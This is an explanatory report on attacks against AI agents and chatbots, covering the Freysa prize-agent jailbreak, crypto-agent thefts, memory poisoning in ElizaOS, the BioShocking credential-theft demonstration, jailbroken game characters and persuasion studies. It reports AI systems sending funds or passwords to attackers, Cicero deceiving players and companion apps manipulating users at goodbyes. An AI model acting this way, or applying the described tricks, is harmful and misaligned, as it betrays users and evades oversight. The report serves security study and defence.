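Freysa's developers instructed the agent never to send the money, whatever anyone told it. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500. The organisers put 70% of the fees into the prize fund and, as The Decoder reported, kept the other 30%. A timer restarted with every message, and ForkLog reported that if it ran out, the last person to write would get 10% of the fund and all the players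 would share the rest.

In total, 195 players sent 482 messages. One player posed as a security auditor and another argued that paying out would build trust between humans and AI, but neither approach worked. The winner, known as p0pular.eth, claimed to have administrator access, told the agent that its function for approving payments was meant for incoming money, and then offered a $100 donation. The agent approved the donation and sent the whole fund of 13.19 ether, worth $47,316. ForkLog repeated the winner's false description of the function as if it were true.

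The Decoder reported that the fee had reached its cap, but The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the final price as $449.22.

One success in 482 attempts is an attack success rate of about 0.2%, lower than the rate contestants achieved against Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest. The one successful attempt still emptied the fund, because nothing limited the size of a payment. The count of 482 probably understates the effort players made. Willison, who regards Freysa as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive, points out that anyone could inspect the agent's instructions and source code. A player could therefore have practiced on a copy before paying to send a message.

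In PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*, security executive Seth Geftic says that Freysa was a crypto game and not simply a flaw in a financial application. That is fair, since the developers wanted someone to be able to win. An agent that manages somebody's savings could still have the same design, in which a model reads messages from strangers and decides whether to use the function that moves money. Only a written instruction protected Freysa's fund, and the winner got around it with a written message.

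Players of Tensor Trust were already using this idea in 2023, when they told a model guarding an imaginary bank that its rules had changed.

### Thefts from cryptocurrency agents

In March 2025 AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported that the agent sent the money after receiving two malicious replies, which resembles the Freysa case. However, the agent's maintainer said that an attacker had broken into the dashboard used to control it, and that nobody had manipulated the agent itself. If so, this was an ordinary break-in. The maintainer had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, and The Block noted that no detailed technical account was available to confirm it.

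Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent, lost its money in February 2026, though no one needed to deceive it. A user on X asked it for a small amount of cryptocurrency. According to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, the agent sent about 52,439,000 tokens of its own memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, instead of the intended 52,439. Finance Magnates valued them at roughly $250,000, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) put the figure at $441,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because there were too few buyers.

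A theft in May 2026 was closer to Freysa. The company Bankr runs a bot that sends cryptocurrency when its users post a request on X. The bot automatically creates a cryptocurrency wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, X's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed the theft from public posts, though the attacker had deleted the original message. Someone posted a payment order in Morse code, Grok translated it in a public reply, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. The bot sent tokens worth between $155,000 and $200,000. A Bankr developer said 80% of the funds had come back.

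As in Freysa, a model's output released money without a separate check. But nobody had to convince Grok that its rules had changed or that an outgoing payment was an incoming one. Grok translated some text, a normal task for a chatbot, and Bankr's bot gave the translation far too much authority, so training Grok to recognize false stories would not have fixed the problem.

Bankr later halted trading after a second attack, in which 14 wallets lost about $150,000. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* reported that Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, again blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. But Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets because the attacker might have their seed phrases, the secret words that give full control of a wallet. An attacker with those words would not need to fool a model. The size of the loss is also uncertain,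 because SlowMist found about $440,000 in addresses linked to the attack.

All these losses came after Freysa, but no account of them attributes a technique to it. None of the agents appears to have mistaken a payment for a deposit, as Freysa did. Bankr's bot had the same design weakness as Freysa, but the attacker could have found it by reading about how the bot worked.

### False memories

Researchers have come closer to repeating Freysa's winning idea than any known thief has. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied ElizaOS, free software for building cryptocurrency agents. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million. The researchers, mostly from Princeton University, connected one agent to X, gave it a wallet and replied to it with a plain request for 0.001 ether. The agent paid, first in test currency and then in real money. It stopped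 paying when the researchers marked text from X as data that it should not obey.

That defence did not stop attackers from planting a false memory. ElizaOS stores all its users' conversations in one shared history, which the bot consults before it acts. An attacker can post a Discord message containing an invented earlier conversation in which the bot accepts a new rule about where to send payments. The bot stores the message, and when somebody else later asks it on X to make a payment, it finds the rule in its history and sends the money to the attacker. Patlan and colleagues demonstrated this with test currency.

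The false-memory attack and p0pular.eth's winning message in Freysa both made a model accept a stranger's text as a genuine change to the rules on payments. This appears to be an example of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues described. The Freysa message was part of the game and took effect at once, but a false memory can take effect weeks later and cost an innocent user money.

Patlan and colleagues also tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on more than 150 tasks. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 3.7, resisted almost all the prompt injections but acted on 55.1% of the false memories. Newer models may do better, but Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, still listed poisoned memory among four ways research teams had broken agents within ten days that July.

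The Princeton work appeared about four months after Freysa, but the game probably didn't influence it. Patlan and colleagues cite 52 works, and Freysa is not among them. They do cite a blog post from May 2024, six months before Freysa ended, which showed how to plant false memories in ChatGPT. In a plain-language account of the research, Princeton University warns that the same weaknesses would matter for any agent that can spend from a credit card or a PayPal account.

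### A puzzle that asks for a password

An AI browser contains an agent that can read web pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. In June 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, published a demonstration called BioShocking, after the video game BioShock, whose main character is brainwashed into believing a false reality. In the demonstration, a web page drew the browser's agent into a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, then presented handing over the user's login details as the way to win.

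LayerX tried this on five AI browsers and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. All six agents copied login details from a page on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and gave them to the supposed attacker. The details came from a harmless text file in a test environment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, none of the agents flagged the theft as a breach of its rules.

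LayerX had told the companies months earlier, and it lists their responses as follows.

| Product | Company | Date reported | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed the problem |
| Fellou | ASI X | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | None |
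| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a fix, which failed |

This account comes from LayerX alone. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that it had contacted the companies but printed no replies, and SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* also relied on LayerX for the companies' responses. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported that most of the companies had not fixed the problem, also citing LayerX. LayerX doesn't give the date of its last test on each product, so some of its list could have been out of date by June. It also doesn't explain OpenAI's fix, and a fix that recognised only LayerX's page would do little against a different game.

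LayerX gives no success rate. All six agents failed at least once, which is serious, but the attack could work every time or have needed many attempts. In the demonstration, the user was already logged in to an account worth stealing from, opened the malicious page and asked the agent to play. LayerX reports no victims. It also has a commercial interest in the danger because it sells protection against such attacks. When it announced its sale to the internet company Akamai, it advertised "real-time AI usage control".

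OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* nevertheless classes the demonstration as an incident that caused harm. This is wrong, because the only thing anyone lost was a planted file. An AI wrote the assessment, as well as the one for the grandmother jailbreak.

Independent research makes LayerX's result easier to believe. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading what another displays. An agent can undermine the policy if it can read a page in one tab and type what it learnt into another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined how seven AI browsers handled this. The University of Washington, where they work, reports that four of the seven gave attackers ways around the policy and that the team successfully attacked one. The study came out two months before LayerX's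 demonstration, so it does not confirm that the puzzle works, but it suggests that in some AI browsers little besides the model's judgement stops a hostile page from reaching the user's other accounts.

### Playing a game and bringing one along

The Freysa game exposed a weakness in the agent. Everyone involved knew they were playing, and the organisers had put the money there for somebody to take. In BioShocking, the attacker introduces a game to an agent that has other work to do, and the user may see only a puzzle.

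BioShocking is a clear case of game framing. The state-linked hackers who told Gemini they were in a hacking contest did something similar, although they typed the story in themselves. The message that won Freysa's game misled the agent about what one of its functions did. It did not need game framing because the agent was already in a game.

Hobbyists used a version of game framing in February 2023, in the scoring game of the DAN 5.0 prompt. LayerX first reported BioShocking to a company more than two and a half years later. This timing is consistent with the idea having spread from hobbyists to LayerX, but the two share no matching text, and LayerX credits the plot of a video game. The general idea worked on the agents that LayerX tested. Nobody is known to have used it to rob anyone, so the lead time before criminal use can't be measured yet.

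Freysa could have been a more useful warning. By the end of November 2024, 17 months before the theft from Grok's wallet, anyone building a payment agent could have learnt from the game that a written instruction is poor protection for a fund. The game also showed why a bot should not be able to empty a wallet based only on a model's reply, although Bankr could not have learnt from it to expect Morse code.

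Watching players would be much less useful against an attack like BioShocking, because no human plays the attacker's game. The puzzle is on the attacker's page, and no game studio has a record of it. The company that makes the browser is better placed to notice that an agent has switched from solving a puzzle to copying a password.

### Defences that still work when the model is fooled

Companies are giving agents easier access to money. In August 2026, the internet company Cloudflare launched wallets that let agents shop and pay on a user's behalf, according to IBTimes UK's *Cloudflare Builds a Browser Only AI Agents Can Use* (2026). The cases so far suggest that protecting such a wallet should not depend entirely on a model's ability to recognise a false story.

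Freysa's instruction never to pay depended on that, as does LayerX's suggestion that agents raise an alarm when a page tells them the usual rules no longer apply. An attacker could avoid the alarm by choosing different words. Patlan and colleagues told models to ask the user to confirm every payment. This helped against ordinary prompt injections, but models often acted on false memories anyway, because the fooled model was also the one deciding whether to ask. A separate detection model, PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the false memories.

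Training worked much better. When Patlan and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on examples of the attack, the success rate of false memories fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model became slightly better at its ordinary tasks. But they measured the drop on 121 attacks against simple tasks, and the attacks were of the kind the model had trained on.

A spending limit enforced by ordinary software works no matter how convincing a story is. With a $100 limit, Freysa's winner would have received only $100, although that would have spoiled the game. The same limit would have prevented nearly all of Lobstar Wilde's loss, which involved no false story to detect. A list of approved recipients would probably have stopped the theft from Grok's wallet. CryptoSlate recommends that software outside the model check the recipient, amount and token type before any payment.

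Such controls have drawbacks. Patlan and colleagues point out that a fixed list is inconvenient for anyone who often pays new people, and that an attacker might get into the list or trick the owner into changing it. Developers can also remove a control by accident. An earlier version of Bankr's bot had a hard-coded rule to ignore replies from Grok, to stop one model from passing an injection to another. According to the Bankr developer, a rewrite of the software left out the rule. After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block and reminded owners that they could already switch off payments triggered by replies on X.

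User confirmation can also work, provided that ordinary software writes the request rather than the agent. If Freysa's agent had written its own, it might well have asked someone to accept a $100 donation, instead of showing that 13.19 ether was about to leave the fund. Patlan and colleagues suggest sending such requests through a separate channel, such as email or a phone notification, but consider them a last resort because they defeat the purpose of automation. People who approve dozens of payments a day may also stop reading the requests.

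LayerX thinks its attack would have failed if the agents had asked a simple question before copying anything from GitHub. Spending limits don't prevent this kind of theft, because a password is only a few characters long and its owner can't get it back once a thief has read it. Restricting what the agent can reach is safer. LayerX advises users to decide which accounts an agent needs and to withdraw its access afterwards.

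Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison (2025) discussed in *Prompt injection*, is a broader design rule. Under it, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or sending information out. The agents in LayerX's demonstration had all three. If they had lacked access to the GitHub account, the puzzle could have fooled them without exposing the user's password. The rule is inconvenient, though, because an agent that books a holiday has to read strangers' web pages, know the traveller's details and pay the hotel.

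## AI characters in commercial video games

The goal of Freysa was to trick the AI agent. Since 2025, studios have also used language models to run non-player characters (NPCs), which no human controls, in ordinary commercial games. These characters fight beside players, befriend them or send them on errands. Many players have tried to trick them anyway, and outsiders know the results mainly from clips and screenshots that players chose to post.

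### Darth Vader's first morning

Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader at 7 a.m. Eastern time on 16 May 2025. His lines were generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash and voiced with an AI copy of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice. By 8:30, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), people on X were sharing a clip in which a streamer called Loserfruit swore at Vader while demanding to know what he ate, and Vader repeated the swear word while telling her off for it. Forty minutes later, another player posted a clip in which Vader used a homophobic slur in response to a question about British slang for cigarettes.

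Epic announced a fix at 11:19. According to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic said it had made the fix within 30 minutes of the swearing, which would mean about 9 a.m. or earlier. If so, the clip of the slur appeared after the fix, although the player may have recorded it earlier. Game File reported that Epic had also corrected the answer in that clip, but Epic's short statements did not explain how either fix worked.

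Players also seem to have got Vader to say a joke name that looks innocent in writing and is rude only when spoken. A filter that checks the text of a reply could easily miss it. Any product that reads a model's text aloud could have this weakness. In a bank's telephone assistant, for example, it would cause little more than embarrassment.

Epic also had a defence that didn't depend on catching every bad reply. Vader left the squad if a player kept trying to make him break his rules, and the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. Pfister and colleagues found that a similar limit in the password game Gandalf would have stopped most of the attacks that got past every other defence. But in Fortnite, a determined player could start another session.

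After the episode, Epic still promised to share the technology, and what it had learnt from Vader, with people who build their own games, called islands, inside Fortnite (Epic Games, *State of Unreal 2025 highlights for Fortnite creators*, 2025). Island makers have been able to publish AI characters since 30 July 2026. Rules set before that date, in Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), forbid them to create a character that acts as a romantic partner or gives medical advice, or to design one to get round Epic's safety systems. Because the rules apply to the people who make the characters, they do not stop a player from talking a character that complies with them into a romance.

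### Rewards for imaginary errands

Where Winds Meet is a martial-arts game set in tenth-century China, and a few hundred of its many characters are chatbots. Its developer, Everstone Studio, announced a launch date of 14 November 2025 in PlayStation Blog's *Where Winds Meet* (2025), and the international version later reached 15 million players, according to The World of Chinese. Before the launch, a Wccftech reviewer could only get the chatbots to repeat set lines. By 17 November, Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* (2025) reported that they were working and that players were testing their limits.

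PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* describes a player who convinced a guard called Zhao Dali that he had fathered a child, demanded child support and then told him that the child had died. Zhao also gave advice on cooking with ketchup, while admitting that China had no tomatoes at the time. The writer had not yet seen a character use a slur. The exchange closest to a dangerous request appears in GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* (2025). A player asked Zhao about making large fireworks and then suggested using them for an assassination. Zhao reacted with horror, and the article doesn't mention him giving any instructions.

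Accepting a false story is hardly a fault in a character meant to play along with stories. It matters more when the game rewards the player based on what the character accepts as true. Characters in Where Winds Meet set small tasks, such as hiding some treasure, and a player who completes one gains a friend who occasionally sends gifts. PCGamesN described two ways to get the gifts without completing the tasks.

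A Reddit user called Hakkix found that if he kept repeating the end of whatever a character said as a question, the character would eventually thank him and end the conversation. Players named this after Solid Snake, the hero of the Metal Gear games, who is famous for talking that way. Outlook Respawn's *Where Winds Meet AI exploit lets players skip quests* suggests that the character became confused or exasperated. The model may instead have continued the scene to its usual happy ending because it met no resistance.

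The other method, writing actions in brackets, has a clearer explanation. The game's characters describe their own actions this way, and players discovered that they could do the same. When a player wrote in brackets that he had handed over the missing item, the characters often responded as if he had. This looks like the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, in which a model infers who is speaking from the style of the text. The player's claim was written like the game's own narration, so the model seems to have treated it as a real event in the game.

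Ordinary software could have checked whether the player had the item. Epic's example of a city gate guard includes such a check by requiring the player to reach a certain level as well as persuade the guard. The same precaution would protect a payment agent, which should look up whether a bill has been paid instead of relying on the customer's claim.

Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) reported that a player also used bracketed actions to lead a character through a fairly mild sex scene. Neither Kotaku nor PCGamesN reported a fix from Everstone, and it is unclear whether the studio keeps the conversations.

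They did not identify the model either. Some players thought it was less sophisticated than ChatGPT. The game's publisher, NetEase, has been more open about Justice Mobile, another of its martial-arts games. TechNode's *NetEase's martial arts game Justice Mobile introduces DeepSeek-powered character* (2025) lists models from six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Where Winds Meet could be using one of these, but that is a guess. Without knowing the model, a company elsewhere can't tell whether its own product is likely to share the characters' weaknesses.

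### Ryza's three filters

RyzaChat:AI is a phone game in which players chat with Ryza, the heroine of several games in the Atelier series. Its developer, SpiralAI, had warned players about misuse by 28 August 2026, soon after the game came out in Japan. Zotomayor (2026) reported in *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* that some players had got Ryza to give explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies. SpiralAI calls this prompt injection, although getting an explicit reply past the filters is also a jailbreak.

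*Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs* (Zotomayor, 2026) describes several layers of protection that SpiralAI had built into the game. A separate "Game Master" AI reads each message first and removes inappropriate words. The model that plays Ryza then avoids subjects unrelated to her or her world. Finally, the system deletes any reply that contains inappropriate expressions and keeps such content out of Ryza's memory, so one bad conversation should not affect the next.

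Players still got around the screening. At the end of September, SpiralAI announced that an October update would restrict what players could type and said it was considering a limit on message length. A length limit would hinder long fictional set-ups like the DAN prompt, but it would do little against a false claim in brackets or a short question with a double meaning, like the one that worked on Vader. In Zotomayor's account, SpiralAI did not name the model in either announcement.

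SpiralAI's system screens every message, so the company is well placed to see what players try. It has promised to keep monitoring. Zotomayor does not report how long the company keeps the conversations, or whether it found the jailbreaks in its own records or on social media, where players were posting them.

SpiralAI complained that people had posted altered and forged screenshots that misrepresented the game, and it has begun asking websites to remove them. A forged screenshot of Ryza saying something shocking would look like a successful jailbreak to anyone without the original conversation. This is a serious problem for outsiders who study these games, because most of their evidence is screenshots.

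### A character with one secret

In *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets* (2025), Shiomi, Lian and colleagues at Hiroshima University tested a game character under more controlled conditions. They invented John, a medieval nobleman who had once belonged to a secret society, the Shadow Council, and instructed him never to reveal this to the player. They then wrote 30 messages of the kind a player might send. Some asked him directly, some tried to win his trust, and others told him to ignore his instructions.

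They counted three leaks in 30 attempts, a rate of 10%. With so few attempts, the true rate for messages like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The test used one model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and John had no memory of earlier messages. Tensor Trust and Gandalf had already tested secret-keeping with hundreds of thousands of attacks, so the Hiroshima study adds little to what researchers knew about models in general.

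Its count of three leaks is also generous, and a stricter judge might have counted only one. In one reply, John said he sought the Shadow Council's knowledge, which hints at a connection. In another, he exclaimed that the player had been a member, when the secret was that John had been one. In the third, after the researchers told him to pretend he was dreaming and confess, he mentioned rumours about the council, which reveals that the society exists but not that he belonged to it.

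A spoiled plot does little harm, but Shiomi and colleagues warn that confidential details about a game's development could leak in the same way if a studio put them in a character's instructions. Game File reported that someone found some of the guardrails for Fortnite's Darth Vader by looking through the game's code, without having to trick the character.

### Did any of the tricks start in these games?

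Most of the techniques players used were older than the games. PC Gamer treated the jokes players used to trick Vader as familiar pranks, and in a headline about Where Winds Meet it called what players did "standard". People had been inventing fictions to change how chatbots behave since DAN. Hakkix's repeated questions, which came from a joke about a video-game hero, may be a new way to manipulate a model, but they are of little use to someone who wants it to do something specific.

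The bracket trick is the strongest candidate for a new technique with wider uses, but its underlying idea was at least a year old. Freysa's winner had also got an agent to act on a false account of what was happening. Players in Where Winds Meet probably worked out their version independently, by copying how the characters wrote.

None of this shows that players pasted published jailbreaks into the games. The players' descriptions contain no text that matches a known prompt, and SpiralAI has not released the messages that got past its filters. It seems more likely that players adapted general ideas they already had to the character they were talking to.

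No documented case shows a technique spreading from a commercial game to a consequential system. The theft from Grok's wallet came six months after the bracket trick appeared in November 2025, but the thief made no false claim about a completed task, and nothing besides the timing connects the theft to the game.

The lack of cases is partly due to a lack of records. Moderators had removed the sex scene in Where Winds Meet from Reddit, so few people would have seen it if the player had not sent Kotaku his screenshot. Millions of players must have had far more conversations than they posted. A thief who got an idea from a game would also have no reason to mention it.

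However, better records might not have revealed much more. Hobbyists' jailbreaks were documented in detail on public forums, yet Shen and colleagues did not trace any of them to a crime. The game tricks that became public would have been of little use to criminals, who could find stronger attacks on the same forums. For these three games, it is therefore more likely that little or nothing spread than that a major transfer went unnoticed. This conclusion would be stronger if someone had been able to search the conversations.

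### Who holds the conversations

When a studio uses another company's model, players' words pass through both companies, and either could keep them. The Walt Disney Company told players that Epic would not store audio or transcriptions of their conversations with Vader. *Fortnite players can speak with Darth Vader*, a news report on Epic's explanation, adds that players' audio went directly to Gemini and that Epic could read a transcript of Vader's replies if a player reported him. From the reply alone, Epic could see that Vader had used a slur but not how the player got him to do it. Epic knew about the cigarettes question at least partly because the player had posted the clip.

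Epic later changed both parts of this arrangement. In April 2026 Google's cloud service was still processing conversations with the new island characters. By November, Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* described models that Epic hosts itself, so Google may no longer see what players say. When someone reports a character, Epic now receives a text log of both sides of the conversation and uses it to improve its safeguards, but it does not store other transcripts. According to Epic Games' *Fortnite Ecosystem v41.30*, island makers get charts and metrics on how players use the characters. These might show an odd jump in activity but not its cause.

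Epic's logs are therefore a biased sample. Players have a reason to report a character that offends them, and parents might too, but players have good reason to keep quiet about a trick they have found, especially if it brings rewards. Epic will learn about swearing much more reliably than about a character that can be fooled into opening a gate.

Other companies may keep more data. TechSpot reported that HoYoverse, which makes Genshin Impact, revised its privacy policy in January 2026 so it could train its models on what users enter unless they opt out. The policy left players unsure which data this covered. A studio could instead ship a small model, like the one in the Hiroshima study, that runs on the player's own machine. Then neither the studio nor a model provider would necessarily have a log.

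A studio that has logs has good reasons to keep them private. They may contain children's conversations or sexual role-play, and players may react badly to learning that anyone reads them, as players of the text game AI Dungeon did in 2021. A studio also has little to gain from publicising its character's worst replies. SpiralAI said its restrictions were needed to protect Ryza and the series, and a public collection of successful jailbreaks would harm both.

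The model provider has more use for the information, because the same weakness could affect its other customers. But Epic corrected Vader's replies within hours, and after a fix like that a studio gains little from telling its provider what went wrong, though it would have an incentive to report a problem it couldn't fix itself. The provider may be reluctant to tell a bank that players have just fooled the model the bank rents, and has even less reason to tell a competitor. Gray Swan avoided much of this difficulty in its contests by collecting attacks from people who knew the purpose and deciding in advance who would receive the attacks.

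Studios could describe a trick to the model's provider without sharing the conversation. Epic could have told Google that a question about slang produced a slur, and Everstone could tell its provider that players were faking actions in brackets. This would remove most of the privacy objection, because the descriptions would reveal nothing about particular players, but studios could report only the tricks they had noticed.

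## Persuasion tactics in companion apps and social games

Players tricked Fortnite's Darth Vader into swearing and persuaded characters in Where Winds Meet to reward them for errands they had not run. In companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, the chatbot can also manipulate the user. Most of these apps earn more when people keep talking. If a chatbot can use guilt or curiosity to keep a lonely person talking, a scammer might use the same tactic to take that person's money. So far, there is little evidence that scammers or political campaigners learnt their tactics from such apps.

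### Saying goodbye to a companion

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. Because a farewell signals that the user is about to leave, the researchers looked at how companion apps reply to one.

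The researchers held 200 conversations on each of six widely used apps. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell and recorded the app's reply. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversation and the farewells came from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

Manipulative replies made up 59% of responses to users' goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish gave none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies suggested that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss or described holding the user back by force, and a few ignored the goodbye.

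De Freitas and colleagues had expected Flourish to behave better because it focuses on mental health and, unlike the others, sold no paid extras, but one app is weak evidence for that explanation. Some of the clingy replies may also have come from characters whose creators had made them possessive, since the researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai.

To see whether the tactics worked, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

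| Jessie's reply | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something left to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Hinting at something left to say kept people longest, partly because anyone who wanted to hear the rest had to reply, while the neutral farewell left nothing to answer. But the other tactics also more than doubled the time people stayed, without promising anything more to hear.

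Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to send more messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in 75% of them the person repeated, often politely, that they were leaving. About a third of the people Jessie had pretended to restrain reacted with discomfort or hostility. One participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other people compared the chatbot to possessive or abusive former partners.

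The extra time averaged at most about 80 seconds, and each person met the tactic only once. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tactic would keep working or how someone attached to a companion for months would respond. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to need an established relationship.

The hint also made people no keener to quit than the neutral farewell did. De Freitas says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. Noticing it helps because people who suspect manipulation become less curious, according to a later summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would probably find the pretended restraint and miss the hint, which works better.

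### Diplomacy, Mafia and Among Us

Researchers had already studied AI deception in games where lying is part of the game. In 2022, Meta's AI player Cicero beat human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and eventually betray them. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of such cases, reports that Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep and attacked a player it had agreed not to attack.

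Diplomacy players expect lies and broken alliances. The AI player Cicero told a stranger lie when it implied that it was a human with a girlfriend. This deceived the other player about what they were talking to, and it resembles a romance scam more closely than any broken alliance does.

A system could win at Diplomacy through better tactics alone, so winning does not prove that it is persuasive. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) therefore compared Cicero's and human players' messages with the moves they then made, to identify when each persuaded or deceived.

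Later studies mostly used social deduction games, in which a few players have a secret role and must lie about it. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, each with two mafia members among ten players. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the mafia from transcripts of these games and of 28 games between humans. It identified at least one member 52% of the time in the AI games and 59% of the time in the human games. The researchers conclude that the AI players were better at deception than the humans.

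That conclusion is too strong. Random guessing would have succeeded 38% of the time in the AI games and 40% in the human ones, which accounts for part of the gap. The rest could easily be chance, given so few games. The detector's task also differed, because the AI players wrote roughly 30,000 words in an average game and the humans wrote about 430. In addition, no human tried to catch the AI players.

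Other work on these games suggests how models deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which moves the spaceship game Among Us into a three-dimensional world, cites a 2023 finding that stronger models deceive mainly by arguing more persuasively, not by acting differently. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that earlier studies found reasoning models are often better at lying than at detecting lies. If that holds outside games, a company can't assume that a model that can run a scam will also be good at spotting one.

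### Games in which one model cons another

OpenAI has used two games to test how manipulative its models are. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from a second model, which has an imaginary $100. This is the reverse of the contest in which players talked the agent Freysa out of its fund. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to make another say a secret codeword without realising there is one.

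OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 got a payment from GPT-4o in 57% of conversations. It often asked for just two or three dollars, as human fundraisers do. OpenAI's deep research agent got payments less often but took more money overall, 21% of the total available. GPT-4.5 also won 72% of the codeword games.

The model that gives away imaginary money in MakeMePay is a poor stand-in for a person with savings. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) adapted the game for human participants, but their $100 was also imaginary. OpenAI said in the GPT-4.5 report that it was reconsidering how it measured persuasion, because real influence operations often depend on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Both games lack these conditions, which a companion app can provide.

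The two games measure a model's willingness to comply as well as its skill. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran both games and seven other automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The tests ranked the models very differently, with an average correlation of only 0.25 among the eight reliable tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the two best models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but it came near the bottom in both OpenAI games because it refused to play MakeMeSay and refused nearly every round of MakeMePay.

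A model that refuses to manipulate people may still be able to. In another of the tests, which asked models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its answers. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. The best models' low scores are therefore only limited reassurance, because anyone who bypassed the refusals with a jailbreak might have a very persuasive model.

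### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors, and five scam victims.

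All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said people in their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in messages to translate them, polish them or get a draft reply. Some operations were trying to use AI so that one worker could talk to several victims at once. In one division the researchers studied, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said trafficked workers still cost less than a model, and managers left the final theft to their most skilled people.

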